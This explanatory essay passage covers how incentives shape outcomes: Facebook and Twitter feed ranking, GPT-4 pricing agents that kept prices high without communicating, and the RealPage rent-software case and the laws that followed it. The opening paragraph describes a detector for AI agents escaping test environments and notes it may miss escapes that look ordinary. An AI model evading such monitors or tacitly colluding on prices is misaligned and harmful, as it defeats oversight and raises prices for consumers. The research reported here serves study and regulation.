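Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had already built a system to detect attempts to escape a testing environment. When the system detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the device that stops the courier's van at red lights, the system works whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule. But it has to recognise the attempt, and using an ordinary form on a public website doesn't look much like an escape.

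### Facebook's "angry" reaction

Social media companies reward posts with a place near the top of people's feeds. In 2017 Facebook began counting each of its five newer emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", as five "likes". In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) described this as a formula that fostered rage.

Reason (2021) objected that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and was far more popular, with 11 billion clicks a week compared with 429 million. So overall, the formula rewarded affection much more than anger. That doesn't settle whether it promoted harmful posts, because we can learn little about how people react to political news from how they react to holiday photos.

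In 2018, Facebook's researchers found that posts with many "angry" reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company reduced the reaction's weight in its feed ranking, which limited the spread of such posts, and eventually set the weight to zero.

This is good evidence that removing a reward can reduce a harm even when other rewards remain. But an angry reader can also comment on the post or share it. Suppose a comment is worth 15 points and a reaction 5. A divisive post with 300 "angry" reactions and 100 comments scores 3,000 points, while a holiday photo with 200 "love" reactions scores 1,000. Setting "angry" to zero halves the divisive post's score to 1,500, which is still higher than the photo's.

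### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Twitter never had an "angry" button, so its ranking shows what can happen when a feed rewards only more neutral kinds of engagement. In April 2023, its algorithm predicted ten such kinds, including whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. Because everyone rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

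The table gives each difference in units of the standard deviation of the ratings for the latest tweets. A positive number means the algorithm's choices scored higher.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
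| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations would make the algorithm's average political tweet angrier than about 77% of the latest ones. Users also said they wanted to see the algorithm's political choices less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so a company that judged the feed by that measure would have thought it was serving users well.

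Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that showed each person the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's choices. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so asking people what they wanted did not remove the harm they liked.

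A small change to the simulated feed worked better. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. The company would still need to ask users about tweets, which platforms seldom do.

The study is strong evidence about what Twitter's algorithm selected, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement. The algorithm could also choose tweets from accounts a person didn't follow, and those tweets might be angrier for other reasons. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most.

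It is also unclear whether the effects last. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. But if angry posts reach more people, writers may learn to produce more of them. The experiment would miss this effect because it would make everyone's feed angrier, including the feeds that researchers use for comparison.

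### High prices without an agreement

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but generally lets each firm choose a high price independently, so the profit from high prices remains a reward. Banning agreements has some practical value when human managers set prices, because they often need to talk to each other to keep prices high. Pricing software may be able to keep prices high without such communication.

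*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this in simulated markets where two firms sold similar products. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price over 300 periods. Each copy was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the other firm. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, but the two copies couldn't message each other.

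The demand formula in the experiment makes it possible to calculate what is at stake. Each unit costs 1 to supply.

| Prices | First firm's profit per period | Second firm's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can raise its profit that period by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. If both firms charged that price, one could gain about 7 for one period by cutting to 1.66. But if the rival responded and both prices fell to 1.47, the firm would lose about 11 in every later period. A firm that expects retaliation can therefore do better by keeping its price high, even without a promise from its rival.

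The GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profit, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked directly, agents given the first set also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasized.

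This makes it hard to regulate the instructions. A regulator could ban the command "collude with your competitor", but neither set of instructions contained anything like it. Most businesses would see "maximise long-run profit" as an ordinary request.

The agents wrote plans for the next period, some of which mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Together, these results suggest that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation.

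Later tests with GPT-5.2 also produced high prices, as did tests with unequal firms and with firms that used different pricing algorithms. But the main experiment had only two firms and no new competitor ready to enter the market, which makes it easier to keep prices high. Software can also reduce competition in ways that comparing prices would miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models divided products between themselves without communicating directly.

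Evidence from real markets points the same way but is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But firms choose whether to adopt it, and those expecting to raise their markups may be more likely to buy the software.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. If the software simply helped a station to understand its customers, a single adopter should have gained too. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

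### RealPage and its competitors' data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords supplied confidential information about leases, renewals and occupancy, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. The government also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above what competition would produce.

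Private data can help landlords keep rents high because it exposes hidden discounts. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but gives new tenants the first month free, the real rent over a year is about $1,833 a month. The advertisement doesn't show competitors this discount, but software that uses signed leases can take it into account. A landlord who knows that rivals will quickly match a discount has less reason to offer one.

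RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The main terms restrict the data that RealPage can use:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use private data from competing landlords.
- RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
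- The existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive private data can't distinguish areas within the country at all.

RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private data and stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy. Any limits the software places on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the settlement's approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that a judge has since issued a final consent judgment for one of the landlords, LivCor.

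One critic, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The experiments by Fish and colleagues support part of this objection. Their agents used only the rival's visible prices and their own firm's results, and the settlement lets RealPage use both. However, a city has many landlords, and advertised rents can hide discounts, so landlords should find it harder to keep rents high than the two simulated firms did.

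In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft expects landlords to continue "mostly with business as usual". If Taft is right, the private data may have had little effect on rents, or landlords may be able to get similar results without it. The settlement ended the federal claims against RealPage before a trial could test either explanation. It did not end the separate lawsuits by state attorneys general and tenants, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.

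### Banning the agreement, the data or the result

Two states passed broader laws in 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in any industry if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data, public or private. Firms may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

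New York's law applies only to housing and took effect in December 2025. It targets software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can break the law without speaking to a competitor. The law covers public as well as private data, and RealPage challenged it in court as a restriction on speech.

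Each approach leaves a different way to charge high prices.

| What the rule bans | Example | How prices could stay high |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement | Federal antitrust law, and most of California's AB 325 | Each firm's software independently avoids price cuts |
| Sharing private data | The RealPage settlement | The software uses advertised prices |
| Software that combines landlords' data | New York's law | Landlords watch each other's advertisements themselves |
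| The high price itself | A legal maximum price | Firms charge the maximum or add fees |

A rule against agreements is the easiest to justify, because a firm that independently charges a high price may have a good product or high costs. It is also the easiest for pricing software to satisfy without lowering prices. If two landlords had each used an agent like those in the experiments, a prosecutor might have found no agreement.

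Banning shared data goes further because it removes one way for firms to detect and punish discounts. Regulators can also check compliance by inspecting the software's inputs. New York's ban covers public data as well, which rules out some harmless uses, such as helping a small landlord who doesn't know what to charge.

Only a rule on the price itself directly reduces the remaining gain. In the simulated market, a maximum price of 1.60 would limit each firm's profit to about 27 per period, so the gain from avoiding competition would fall from about 11 to 5. But the researchers could calculate the competitive price because they had written the demand formula, and a city government has no such formula for the city's flats. If a regulator in the simulated market set the maximum at 1.60 and costs then rose to 1.70 per unit, both firms would lose money on every sale.

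The state laws may eventually serve as natural experiments. Researchers could compare buildings that had used the software with similar buildings that hadn't, both in New York and in a state without such a law. They would need data on the rents tenants paid, because a landlord who starts offering a free month again may leave the advertised rent unchanged.
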